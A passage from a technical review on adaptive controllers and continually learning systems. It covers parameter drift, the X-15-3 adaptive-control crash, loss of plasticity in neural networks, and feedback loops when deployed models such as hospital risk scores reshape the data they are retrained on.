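which moves a controller setting θ in the direction that reduces the squared error e² at that moment. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the rule can cause instability, especially when there is a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. In that case the controller keeps correcting an error that its earlier adjustments have already dealt with. During the 1960s and early 1970s, several researchers replaced the MIT rule with rules derived from Lyapunov functions, like the one for k above.

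Those rules also had a weakness, and the standard counterexample comes from work that Rohrs and colleagues published in 1982 and 1985. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite it for the finding that neither the MIT rule nor the Lyapunov rules ensure robustness to bounded disturbances or to unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour of the machine that the designer's equations leave out. In the 1985 simulations, controller settings drifted away much as k does in the example. The theorems still hold, because the simulated systems broke the theorems' assumptions. But the work showed that those assumptions can fail under ordinary conditions, since real machines have both disturbances and unmodelled dynamics.

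Drift need not end in permanent failure. It can also cause bursting, in which a system runs quietly for a long time, suddenly produces large errors, and then settles again. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain it with an example from Anderson (1985), whose simplest version has an output y that changes in steps:

y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t), with u(t) = −θ₁y(t) + θ₂y*

Here y* is the target, and the controller adjusts θ₁ and θ₂. Suppose a = b = 1 and the target is always 1. The output then follows y(t+1) = (1 − θ₁)y(t) + θ₂, and any pair with θ₁ = θ₂ can hold it at 1. While the output stays there, the error is zero whichever of these pairs is in use, so the controller cannot use it to tell a good pair from a bad one. But the loop is stable only for θ₁ between 0 and 2, and small disturbances can push the pair along the line θ₁ = θ₂ until θ₁ gets too close to 2. The output then starts to oscillate, which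 gives the controller informative data again. The controller moves to a safer pair, the output settles, and the drift can resume.

A target that varied enough would prevent this, because different pairs would then produce different errors. The precise condition is persistent excitation. Let φ be the vector of signals that the unknown parameters multiply. The signals are persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that, for every time t,

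∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, with the integral taken from t to t + T

This means that in every window of length T the signals must vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The settings converge to their true values if and only if this condition holds. In the one-gain example φ is x, and the condition fails because the controller drives x to zero, which removes the data it would need to learn a.

Persistent excitation also protects against drift if it is strong enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov give a 1986 result that all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. For a first-order reference model that decays at rate 1, their formula makes the constant 1, so the excitation has to be larger than the worst disturbance. That may be acceptable in a test rig, but passengers would object to constant shaking in an aircraft. Feldbaum described this conflict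 in 1960 under the name "dual control", in which a controller must both probe the machine to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it stable.

### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Most repairs keep the controller's structure and change its adaptation rule. They are designed to make V decrease whenever the errors or settings are large, so that everything stays bounded even under disturbance. The error is then usually no longer guaranteed to go to zero. The drift example, with γ = 1, d = 0.1 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, shows the benefits and drawbacks of each repair.

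A dead zone stops the adaptation while the deviation is small. If k changes only when x is larger than 0.02, k stops at about 5, where d/k equals 0.02, and the loop stays stable. The controller will never correct the remaining deviation. The designer also has to know how large disturbances can get, because a disturbance of 0.4 would require a gain of 20 to bring x within the dead zone, and the loop would become unstable before the gain got that high. The dead band that Wilkinson and colleagues suggested is a variant of the dead zone.

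Leakage continually pulls the gain back towards zero, as the second term in the NF-15B's learning rule did with the network weights. The rule becomes k' = γx² − σk. With σ = 0.0001 per second, the gain settles at about 4.6 and the deviation at about 0.02. The rule keeps k bounded under any bounded disturbance, even if the designer does not know the disturbance's bound. However, a bounded gain can still be too high for the delay. In this example, a disturbance above about 0.62 would take k past the limit of 15.7.

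Leakage can also undo useful adaptation. Suppose that a = 1, so that the machine is unstable without correction, and that the gain k has settled at 2.4. After about two and a half hours without disturbances, k leaks below 1 and the deviation x starts growing from whatever noise is present, until it is large enough to push the gain up again. This is a mild form of bursting, caused by the leakage that was added to prevent drift. The swings get smaller and smaller, and x ends near 0.01 instead of zero.

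Projection keeps the controller's settings within a permitted set. If the controller may not raise k above 10, the gain stays at or below 10 however long the system runs and whatever disturbs it. Annaswamy and Fradkov say this approach guarantees bounded behaviour even under some unmodelled dynamics, which they consider a much harder problem than bounded disturbances. But the designer must know enough in advance to specify a set that contains a good setting for every machine the controller may control and no dangerous setting for any of them. If a were 12, a cap of 10 would prevent the controller from ever stabilising the machine. If the delay were really 0.2 seconds, the stability limit would be 7.9 and the cap would be too high.

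### How fast should a controller adapt?

The proof holds for every positive γ, so it gives no guidance on which value to choose. When the gain starts below a, the largest deviation before the controller gains the upper hand satisfies

x²(max) = x₀² + (a − k₀)²/γ

A higher adaptation gain reduces this peak but also speeds up drift. The table gives the peak for a = 1, k₀ = 0 and x₀ = 1, with no disturbance or delay, alongside the time to instability in the drift example.

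| Adaptation gain γ | Largest deviation | Time until drift makes the loop unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 150 days |
| 1 | 1.4 | 36 hours |
| 100 | 1.0 | 22 minutes |

The slow controller is stable in the sense of the proof, but it lets a deviation of 1 grow tenfold, which could destroy a real machine. With the fast controller, a single jolt that takes x to 2 makes the gain rise at 400 per second, so it passes 15.7 in about 0.04 seconds, before the first delayed correction can arrive.

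L1 adaptive control, which Hovakimyan and Cao set out in a 2010 book, is designed to avoid this trade-off between fast adaptation and robustness. The controller estimates the unknown effects very quickly, but before acting on the estimate it passes it through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations. Proponents claim that this lets the controller adapt as fast as the hardware allows without losing robustness. Critics reply that when adaptation is very fast, the controller hardly counts as adaptive.

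A simple case shows what is at stake in the dispute. Let x' = −x + u + w, where w stands for everything unknown, and let the filter have bandwidth ω. With infinitely fast adaptation, the controller's estimate of w is exactly x' + x − u. The filter turns this into the correction by the equation u' = −ω(u + estimate), which simplifies to

u' = −ω(x' + x)

This is an ordinary proportional-integral controller with fixed settings. If its corrections arrive 0.1 seconds late, it is stable only for ω below 15.7, the same number as in the drift example. The proponents are right that faster estimation no longer reduces the tolerance for delay once someone has chosen ω. But choosing ω still means trading performance against robustness. On this evidence, L1 control makes that trade-off easier to see and to set in advance, which is valuable, but doesn't remove it. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that users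 have reported significant successes with the approach in applications.

### The loss of the X-15-3

The best-documented failure of an adaptive controller happened on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. Only one of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive system built by Honeywell. The US Air Force ordered the MH-96 in 1959, before the Lyapunov rules existed. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the system's design and record.

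The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain. It raised this gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and began a slight self-sustaining oscillation, called a limit cycle. It lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. The system could thus find a high gain without data on speed, altitude or the aircraft's aerodynamics.

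The system flew 65 times from December 1961, at altitudes up to 354,200 feet. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. Only two lasting faults affected its performance in flight. But the gain was not at its critical value most of the time. At high altitude, where the control surfaces had almost no effect, the system drove the gain to its maximum. During descent, the surfaces quickly became effective again, but slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the reduction in gain, so the gain was too high for the denser air.

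On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and large pitch commands used up all their movement. Large, slow signals also saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillation that the MH-96 used to gauge its gain. The gain then rose above the critical value, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, after which it sustained itself.

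On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took off on the aircraft's 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after a B-52 released the aircraft in midair, arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbed its electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on, and the aircraft began a slow drift in yaw. At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it about half a minute later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Within another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

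Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Investigators have disagreed about the controller's part. In NASA's 1971 account, saturation after the spin took away damping and effective control, so the aircraft's violent motions continued until they exceeded its structural limits. Barshi and colleagues blame the controller more for the breakup, because they think the oscillating control surfaces produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. But they trace the start of the accident to the electrical fault, and criticise managers for not requiring environmental tests of the probe and ground control for not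 aborting the flight. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also attribute the accident to a combination of causes, including failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, and faults in the design of the pilot's displays.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the controller a larger role from the beginning. They had no recorded flight data and worked from the radio transcript. Their simulation represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, paused at about 15 degrees as the real one had, and then entered a spinning dive, with the MH-96 in a limit cycle. They concluded that the controller could not adapt its gains enough to cope with the changed aircraft. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking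 manoeuvre before the peak of the flight or the recovery from the spin.

The later NASA work is better evidence for the sequence of events because it draws on telemetry and reconstructed flight data. The simulation shows that a loss of control effectiveness could have caused a similar crash, but not that it caused this one. In all the accounts, the MH-96 failed in the last seconds, in a way engineers had seen on earlier flights. The basic idea is still in use, and according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

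Dydek and colleagues also designed a replacement controller, which they call "provably correct", and it completed the simulated flight under the same failure. Their *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) presents a Lyapunov-based design that switches between precomputed gains and allows for limited actuator movement. They concluded from the earlier simulation that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. Their proof assumes that the actuators have known limits and that a fault reduces the effect of the controls, as the simulated fault did. On the real flight, electrical noise disturbed the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes, and Adams probably misread a display that had two modes. The simulation replaced him with a simple automatic controller that followed the planned speed and altitude.

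## Do learning networks keep their performance over long runs?

Few stability proofs cover networks that adjust all their layers, so engineers rely mainly on experiments to learn how such networks behave over long runs. These experiments have found two kinds of decline, and a test for one can easily miss the other. A network can lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or it can lose the ability to keep learning, which is called loss of plasticity.

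### How new learning overwrites old

A network stores what it has learned about every task in the same weights. Training on new data changes those weights to reduce the error on that data, and nothing in ordinary training protects the old abilities.

An invented model with two weights shows how learning one task can cause forgetting of another. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and training on it sets the weights to (1, 0). Task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 1). Training on B lowers both weights equally until they add up to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). The output for task A is now 0.5, so the model has lost half of what it learned. The weights (1, −1) would solve both tasks, but training on B alone stops at the nearest solution to B. If the two tasks keep alternating, each further round halves the remaining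 error on A. Forgetting is therefore worst for tasks that rarely come back, and many remedies mix old examples into the new training data.

To measure forgetting, researchers train a network on T tasks in turn. Let a(k, j) be its accuracy on task j just after it has trained on task k. Three scores are common:

- Average accuracy is the mean of a(T, j) over all the tasks.
- Forgetting is the best accuracy the network ever had on an earlier task minus a(T, j), averaged over the earlier tasks.
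- Forward transfer is the head start that earlier learning gives on a new task. A common version is a(j−1, j) minus the accuracy of an untrained network on task j, again averaged.

Average accuracy can hide a poor result on one task. *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning* (2020) reports that a network given ordinary training on five tasks in sequence finished with accuracies of 60.6, 77.6, 79.9, 87.7 and 92.4 per cent, from the oldest task to the newest. The average is 79.6 per cent, although the network gets nearly four in ten answers wrong on the first task. A network cannot forget what it never learned, so one that has stopped learning altogether may score very well on forgetting. Forward transfer measures only the start of learning, so a network can score well on it and still finish a task below one trained from scratch. All three scores use accuracy at the boundaries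 between tasks, so they miss any collapse and recovery in between. Measuring how far accuracy falls at its worst requires frequent tests on every task, with the lowest result reported separately.

Some measures of stability can count a system as stable even after it has failed completely. For robots that learn while they operate, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-term Autonomy*, add up the changes in the number of correct predictions from each moment to the next. They count a system as stable if this sum divided by the elapsed time tends to zero. Suppose a robot's detector starts with 900 correct answers out of 1,000 and loses one a day until none are left. The changes add up to 900 however long the robot then runs, so the sum divided by time tends to zero and the system counts as stable. Yan and colleagues also recommend comparing performance with an expected level, which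 would reveal the decline.

### Two thousand tasks in a row

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes the reference experiment on loss of plasticity. The team built a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learns to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It trains on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and is then tested on 200 others. It keeps its weights for the next task, except those of the final layer, which the team reset. The team drew the pairs at random, so the tasks do not get harder over time, and a fall in accuracy means that the network is learning less well.

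The team ran the networks through 2,000 tasks, 30 times for each setting. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. This happened at every step size, which determines how far the weights move at each update. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the networks could still learn something, but most of the benefit of a deep network had gone.

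In another experiment, a larger network learned to recognise 5 classes of object, then 10, and so on up to 100, while still training on the earlier ones. At each stage, the team compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. The earlier learning improved accuracy up to 40 classes but reduced it after that, and by 100 classes the continually trained network was 5 per cent less accurate than the fresh one. A single average over all the stages would have combined the early gain with the late loss.

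The most dramatic results came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to walk using PPO, a widely used algorithm. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. With constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. Dohare and colleagues attribute this collapse to both kinds of decline, because the program lost a good way of walking and then couldn't relearn one. They note that researchers usually stop such experiments at 3 million steps, whereas their own runs lasted up to 100 million.

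### Inactive units, large weights and lost dimensions

Three changes inside the networks accompanied the decline. The first was an increase in inactive units. In the most common design, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the training signal through the unit is also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. In a test with 800 tasks on scrambled images of digits, up to a quarter of the units became inactive.

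The weights also grew. Large weights can make the error very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows training down.

Finally, the networks' internal representations used fewer dimensions. To measure this, the team recorded the outputs of a layer for many examples and calculated their singular values σₖ, which give the strength of each independent pattern in the outputs. With pₖ as each value's share of the total, the effective rank is

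exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern accounts for 97 per cent of the total and the other three for 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A layer like that may be enough for the current task, but most of its units provide little that a new task could use.

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units during ordinary training. The algorithm gives each unit a running score u, which it updates by

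u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. At regular intervals the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb the network's answers. A new unit is safe from replacement for a set number of updates, since it would otherwise have the lowest score straight away. In the 100-class experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the last hidden layer every 200 updates.

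This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it kept the ant's performance from collapsing. On the 5,000th photograph task, the network reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a fresh network. But the score u reflects only the current data, so the algorithm may replace a unit that an old task needs, and Dohare and colleagues say it does not address forgetting. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy on the oldest of the five tasks in the 2020 study from 60.6 to 88.2 per cent, but it made the loss of plasticity worse in the scrambled-digit test.

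### Later experiments

Researchers have since tested how far these results depend on details of the experiment, such as resetting the final layer, which signalled to the networks when a new task began. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) repeats the 2,000 photograph tasks without the reset. It proposes a different cause for the decline: before a new task starts, changing the network's weights in most directions barely affects the error, so training has little slope to follow.

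*A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of tasks to measure retention as well as plasticity. It scores retention as the mean accuracy on the previous ten tasks. This is better than measuring only new learning, but a network at task 2,000 could get a perfect retention score after forgetting the first 1,989 tasks.

The strongest challenge concerns how suddenly the tasks change. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, gave images of digits new random labels for each task. When the labels changed abruptly, a simple network's accuracy on its training images fell from 100 per cent to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in small steps, the network kept most of its ability to learn, and finer steps preserved more of it. Their proof, which resembles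 the slow-variation theorems for control systems, shows that the weights can follow a moving optimum if each change is small and training settles before the next one. It assumes that the error is bowl-shaped around that optimum.

Gradual change does not fully protect a network, however. In one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, only one input bit flipped at a time, and the error still rose after a good start. That network had just five hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks. The ant on the unchanging floor is a more serious counterexample, although the program's own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from.

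Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether larger networks avoid plasticity loss. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on eight languages in rotation. The networks had 5 million to 314 million parameters. After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the network on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

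Every network eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The number of tasks before the decline began roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. A network ten times as large therefore lasts less than seven times as long. The points scatter around this line, and the effect was small enough that the team had to smooth the measurements to find where it began. Extending the formula to much larger models is speculative. The team also found the decline in three of the smaller networks when they mixed all eight languages together from the start, so it does not require a change of task.

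An alarm triggered by growth in the average weight or in the share of inactive units could have missed the loss of plasticity. In the network with 106 million parameters, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while learning was already getting worse. The network with 12 million parameters lost the most plasticity, yet its share of inactive units did not grow after the fifth cycle. Training a copy of the network on something new measures plasticity directly, and an operator could do the same with a live system without altering it.

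### Short tests and settings for long runs

The table compares when the decline became visible with how long the researchers kept going.

| Experiment | Source | Decline first visible | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant on a constant floor | Dohare and colleagues | after about 3 million steps | 50 million steps |
| Growing number of classes | Dohare and colleagues | after 40 classes | 100 classes |
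| Random labels, abrupt changes | Liu and Mou | after about 20 tasks | at least 50 tasks |
| Transformer, 106 million parameters | Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | after about 60 tasks | up to 384 tasks |

The usual test on the ant would have ended when performance peaked. Many studies of continual learning use ten tasks or fewer, too few to reveal any of the declines in the last two rows. Performance often improved before it fell, so a tester extrapolating from the early results would have predicted further improvement.

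The same problem affects the choice of settings. On the photograph tasks, the network with the largest of the three main step sizes did best on the first two tasks but later did worse than the linear network. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* by choosing a program's settings using only the first part of its run and keeping them fixed for the rest. In one test, the program played a simple catching game for 10 million steps, with a change in its input every 10,000 steps. Settings chosen on the first 100,000 steps performed poorly over the whole run under all three selection rules the team used. A learning rate of 0.001 did better in the short trial, but 0.0001 did better over the full run. Choosing a controller's adaptation gain involves a similar trade-off.

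A longer trial helped, but no trial before release can settle the matter. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (2025) analyses a simple statistical model with a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier estimates. The best penalty at each step depends on tasks that have not arrived yet, and cross-validation, the usual method of choosing such settings, may not be valid. Researchers can get round this because they know how long their experiment will last, but the maker of a product with no end date can't. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, tunes separately for experiments of 10 tasks and of 100.

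Published results therefore probably overstate how well products will perform. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) cites a study by Cha and Cho of more than 8,000 experiments, which found that tuning and testing on the same series of tasks greatly overstates a method's ability. The continual backpropagation result on the photographs is open to this objection because Dohare and colleagues chose the method's settings by average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks. The result is good evidence that suitable settings exist, but weaker evidence that a manufacturer could find them before release.

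Learning systems vary in how much their performance depends on their settings. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), which tests learning programs on a continuing video game, found no settings that worked well on all its tasks, although one of the algorithms was fairly insensitive to them. The study was limited to three runs per setting. In language models, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that learning rate and batch size can greatly change how much a model forgets, even when gains on the new task are similar. Mesbahi and colleagues found that several remedies for loss of plasticity did well even with settings from a short trial. For validation, low sensitivity to settings may matter more than a higher peak score.

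### Locked systems decline too

A locked network cannot forget or lose plasticity, because its weights don't change. It can still perform worse if its surroundings change, which is the main argument for letting systems learn after release. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue for this in systems that meet two conditions. The environment must be too complex for the system to find a perfect policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the capacity, time and data it has. The system must also keep receiving a trustworthy reward signal in use. They call this "measurable deployment".

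They argue that under these conditions the best system never stops learning. Its own actions change its environment, which also changes for other reasons. Its owners may revise its goals, and it will meet situations that its training did not include. They accept that a draughts program that already plays perfectly has nothing to gain from further learning.

Their industrial examples are Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, and Lyft, a ride-hailing service. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and uses programmers' responses to train new versions every one and a half to two hours. It made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than an earlier version, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28 per cent. Lyft used online learning to match drivers with riders and reported more than $30 million in additional yearly revenue. Both results are good evidence that learning from use can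 improve a system, but they are gains over earlier systems and do not measure how performance held up over years. Cursor Tab also changes only periodically, so its maker could in principle test each version before release.

Behdin and colleagues also compare locked and learning policies on a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. The learning program kept the pendulum upright over 250,000 steps. Copies of its policy, taken every 30,000 steps and run without further learning, did worse as the rust built up because they had not learned to push hard enough. On a pendulum without rust, the copies did as well as the learner once it had settled. The comparison is fair but limited. The learner adjusted a linear formula with fixed features, so it had no hidden units that could become inactive, and PPO ran more than ten times as long before it collapsed on the ant.

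The argument is weakest where it applies a claim about the best possible learner to the learners that exist. Behdin and colleagues themselves distinguish a problem that calls for continual learning from an algorithm that can do it. On the ant's constant floor, a copy of PPO locked after 3 million steps would have kept walking, while the version that kept learning ended up failing every time. Whether to lock a system therefore depends on which would decline faster over the intended period of use, the locked system as its environment changes or the learner through its own training. Finding out requires a long comparison of the two in realistic conditions.

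A third option is to train a new network from scratch on old and new data, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the most common practice. This avoids both kinds of decline and leaves time to test the network before release, but it can be very expensive, and the network in use goes out of date between updates. Behdin and colleagues object that people then decide when the system should learn, and may decide too late. The operator of a medical device or an aircraft may want people to make that decision.

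Behdin and colleagues advise anyone who leaves learning on to monitor performance continually, to introduce artificial changes during development, and to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner goes wrong. The fallback also needs testing, because it is a locked system. On the rusting pendulum, for example, a copy saved at the start would be too weak to help by the time it was needed.

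## What happens when a system changes the data it learns from?

In most experiments on learning networks, the researchers fixed the series of tasks in advance, so nothing the network did could alter its later data. Systems in real use often alter their later data. A bank's model may rate a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make a default more likely. The bank then trains the next version of the model on the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give this example in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. They also work out where such a loop leads if the owner keeps retraining the model on the newest data.

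### When retraining settles and when it runs away

Suppose a system predicts a single number θ, and the average outcome is a + εθ once people have acted on the prediction. Here a is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction, and ε is the strength of the feedback. If retraining picks the prediction with the smallest squared error on the latest data, the next version predicts the latest average:

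θ' = a + εθ

Retraining leaves the prediction unchanged at θ* = a/(1 − ε). Since θ' − θ* = ε(θ − θ*), each round multiplies the difference from θ* by ε. The loop therefore settles if ε is between −1 and 1. Otherwise it settles only if it starts exactly at θ*. The table shows what happens when a = 1 and the first version predicts 1.

| Version | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.1 | ε = −1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
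| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.31 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4.64 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 6.11 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 15.9 | −0.76 |

The predictions settle at 2 when ε = 0.5 and grow without limit when ε = 1.1. When ε is negative, predicting an outcome makes it less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because an app has predicted a jam there. At ε = −1.1, the predictions swing more and more widely.

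An ordinary release test would miss the runaway. Each version in the middle column predicts exactly the average of its training data, so a test on other data from the same period would show no error. But once the fifth version is in use, the average outcome moves to 7.7, and its prediction is 1.6 too low.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people use a model with settings θ. D is ε-sensitive if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ') is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ'. They measure the distance between two distributions by how far, on average, one would have to move the data points to turn one into the other. The theorem also requires the model's loss to be bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least γ in every direction, and its slope to change by at most β per unit of change in the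 settings or the data. Repeated retraining then converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

For squared error in the one-number example, γ and β are both 2, which gives the limit of 1 again.

If one of these conditions fails, retraining may still settle, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that it is no longer guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, and the model jumps between −1 and 1 forever, no matter how weak the feedback is. Networks with hidden layers generally don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the learning systems that companies now sell. The theorem also assumes that the same model would produce the same data whenever the owner released it, which is doubtful over long periods because customers and opponents learn too.

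The conditions are stricter still when each round uses a finite sample. The proof then requires the feedback to be less than half as strong as it could be with unlimited data, and it guarantees only that the model ends up within some distance δ of the stable point. The required sample size grows like (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the number of values in each record. With ten values and εδ = 0.05, that is about ten trillion records, ignoring constants. Real systems may need far fewer, but the proof doesn't cover smaller samples, so evidence that they are stable has to come from experiments.

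Retraining on older data as well can help. If each version trains on equal amounts of data from the last two versions, the swings in the one-number example die out at ε = −1.1. At ε = 1.1 the predictions still diverge, but by about 7 per cent a round instead of 10. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that methods of this kind converge for a broader class of problems than retraining on the newest data alone. The example suggests that they work best against feedback that makes a system overshoot. When feedback amplifies itself, they mainly slow the divergence, which gives people more time to notice it.

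### Stable, accurate and harmful

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but it may not be the best model overall. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where the feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts ½ + θX. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the average squared error on the data each model produces is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

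With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts a 64 per cent chance of heads when X is +1, which matches the true chance. The model with the lowest error predicts 75 per cent when the true chance is 67.5 per cent. Although it is less well calibrated, its average error is lower (0.225 against 0.230) because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more predictable. If the system predicted people's behaviour instead of coin flips, a developer who optimised for accuracy alone would reward it for making people easier to predict.

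The two models are close together if the feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. But both models are judged by prediction error, which doesn't measure how the predictions affect people. In the one-number example with ε = 0.5, the stable prediction of 2 is right on average, but the average outcome would have been 1 without the feedback. If the outcome is the number of loan defaults, the model has doubled defaults while looking perfectly accurate.

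### Risk scores in hospitals

In medicine the feedback is often negative, because doctors who see a prediction of harm act to prevent that harm. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the more accurate the model and the more effective the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting the model to newer data may not be the best response.

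Refitting a risk score can be dangerous when people have acted on the earlier score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical influenza risk assessment that leads to widespread vaccination. A later assessment, based on data from the vaccinated population, finds low risk and might suggest that nobody needs the vaccine. The first score estimated patients' risk when doctors had no score to act on. The new score estimates their risk when doctors act on the first score, which doctors will no longer see once it is replaced.

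Liley and colleagues prove that, in their model, when versions are repeatedly replaced in this way, the scores either converge or eventually alternate between two values. If they alternate, one version gives a certain type of patient a high score, so doctors treat these patients intensively and their results improve. The next version then gives the same type of patient a low score, which suggests to doctors that these patients need little attention.

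Retraining can also be unsafe when it converges. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would suffer a complication without extra treatment, and treatment in response to a score of θ lowers that share by 0.5θ. Retraining settles at a score of 40 per cent, which correctly forecasts the share who suffer the complication after treatment. But a doctor who reads it as the risk without extra treatment will underestimate that risk by a third. Liley and colleagues also show that a method that fits the data better can produce worse results in use than the method it replaced, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

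The most detailed medical evidence comes from a simulation. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), explains the method. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on the first to predict which patients would die. To simulate its use in the next period, they gave each correctly predicted death a set chance of being changed to a survival in the records, as if doctors had acted on the alert and saved the patient. They retrained the model after every period and left the altered records in place.

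The team set the model's alarm threshold so that it would catch 90 per cent of deaths, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm. After one retraining, specificity had fallen by between 9 and 39 per cent of its original value. In the preprint, the largest fall was from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. This happened at the lowest rate of prevention, when doctors acted successfully on only 5 per cent of the correct alerts.

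Performance in the simulation then roughly levelled off after one or two rounds instead of continuing to decline. Average specificity across all retrainings was 0.60 without feedback, 0.48 when doctors prevented 5 per cent of the predicted deaths, and 0.41 when they prevented half.

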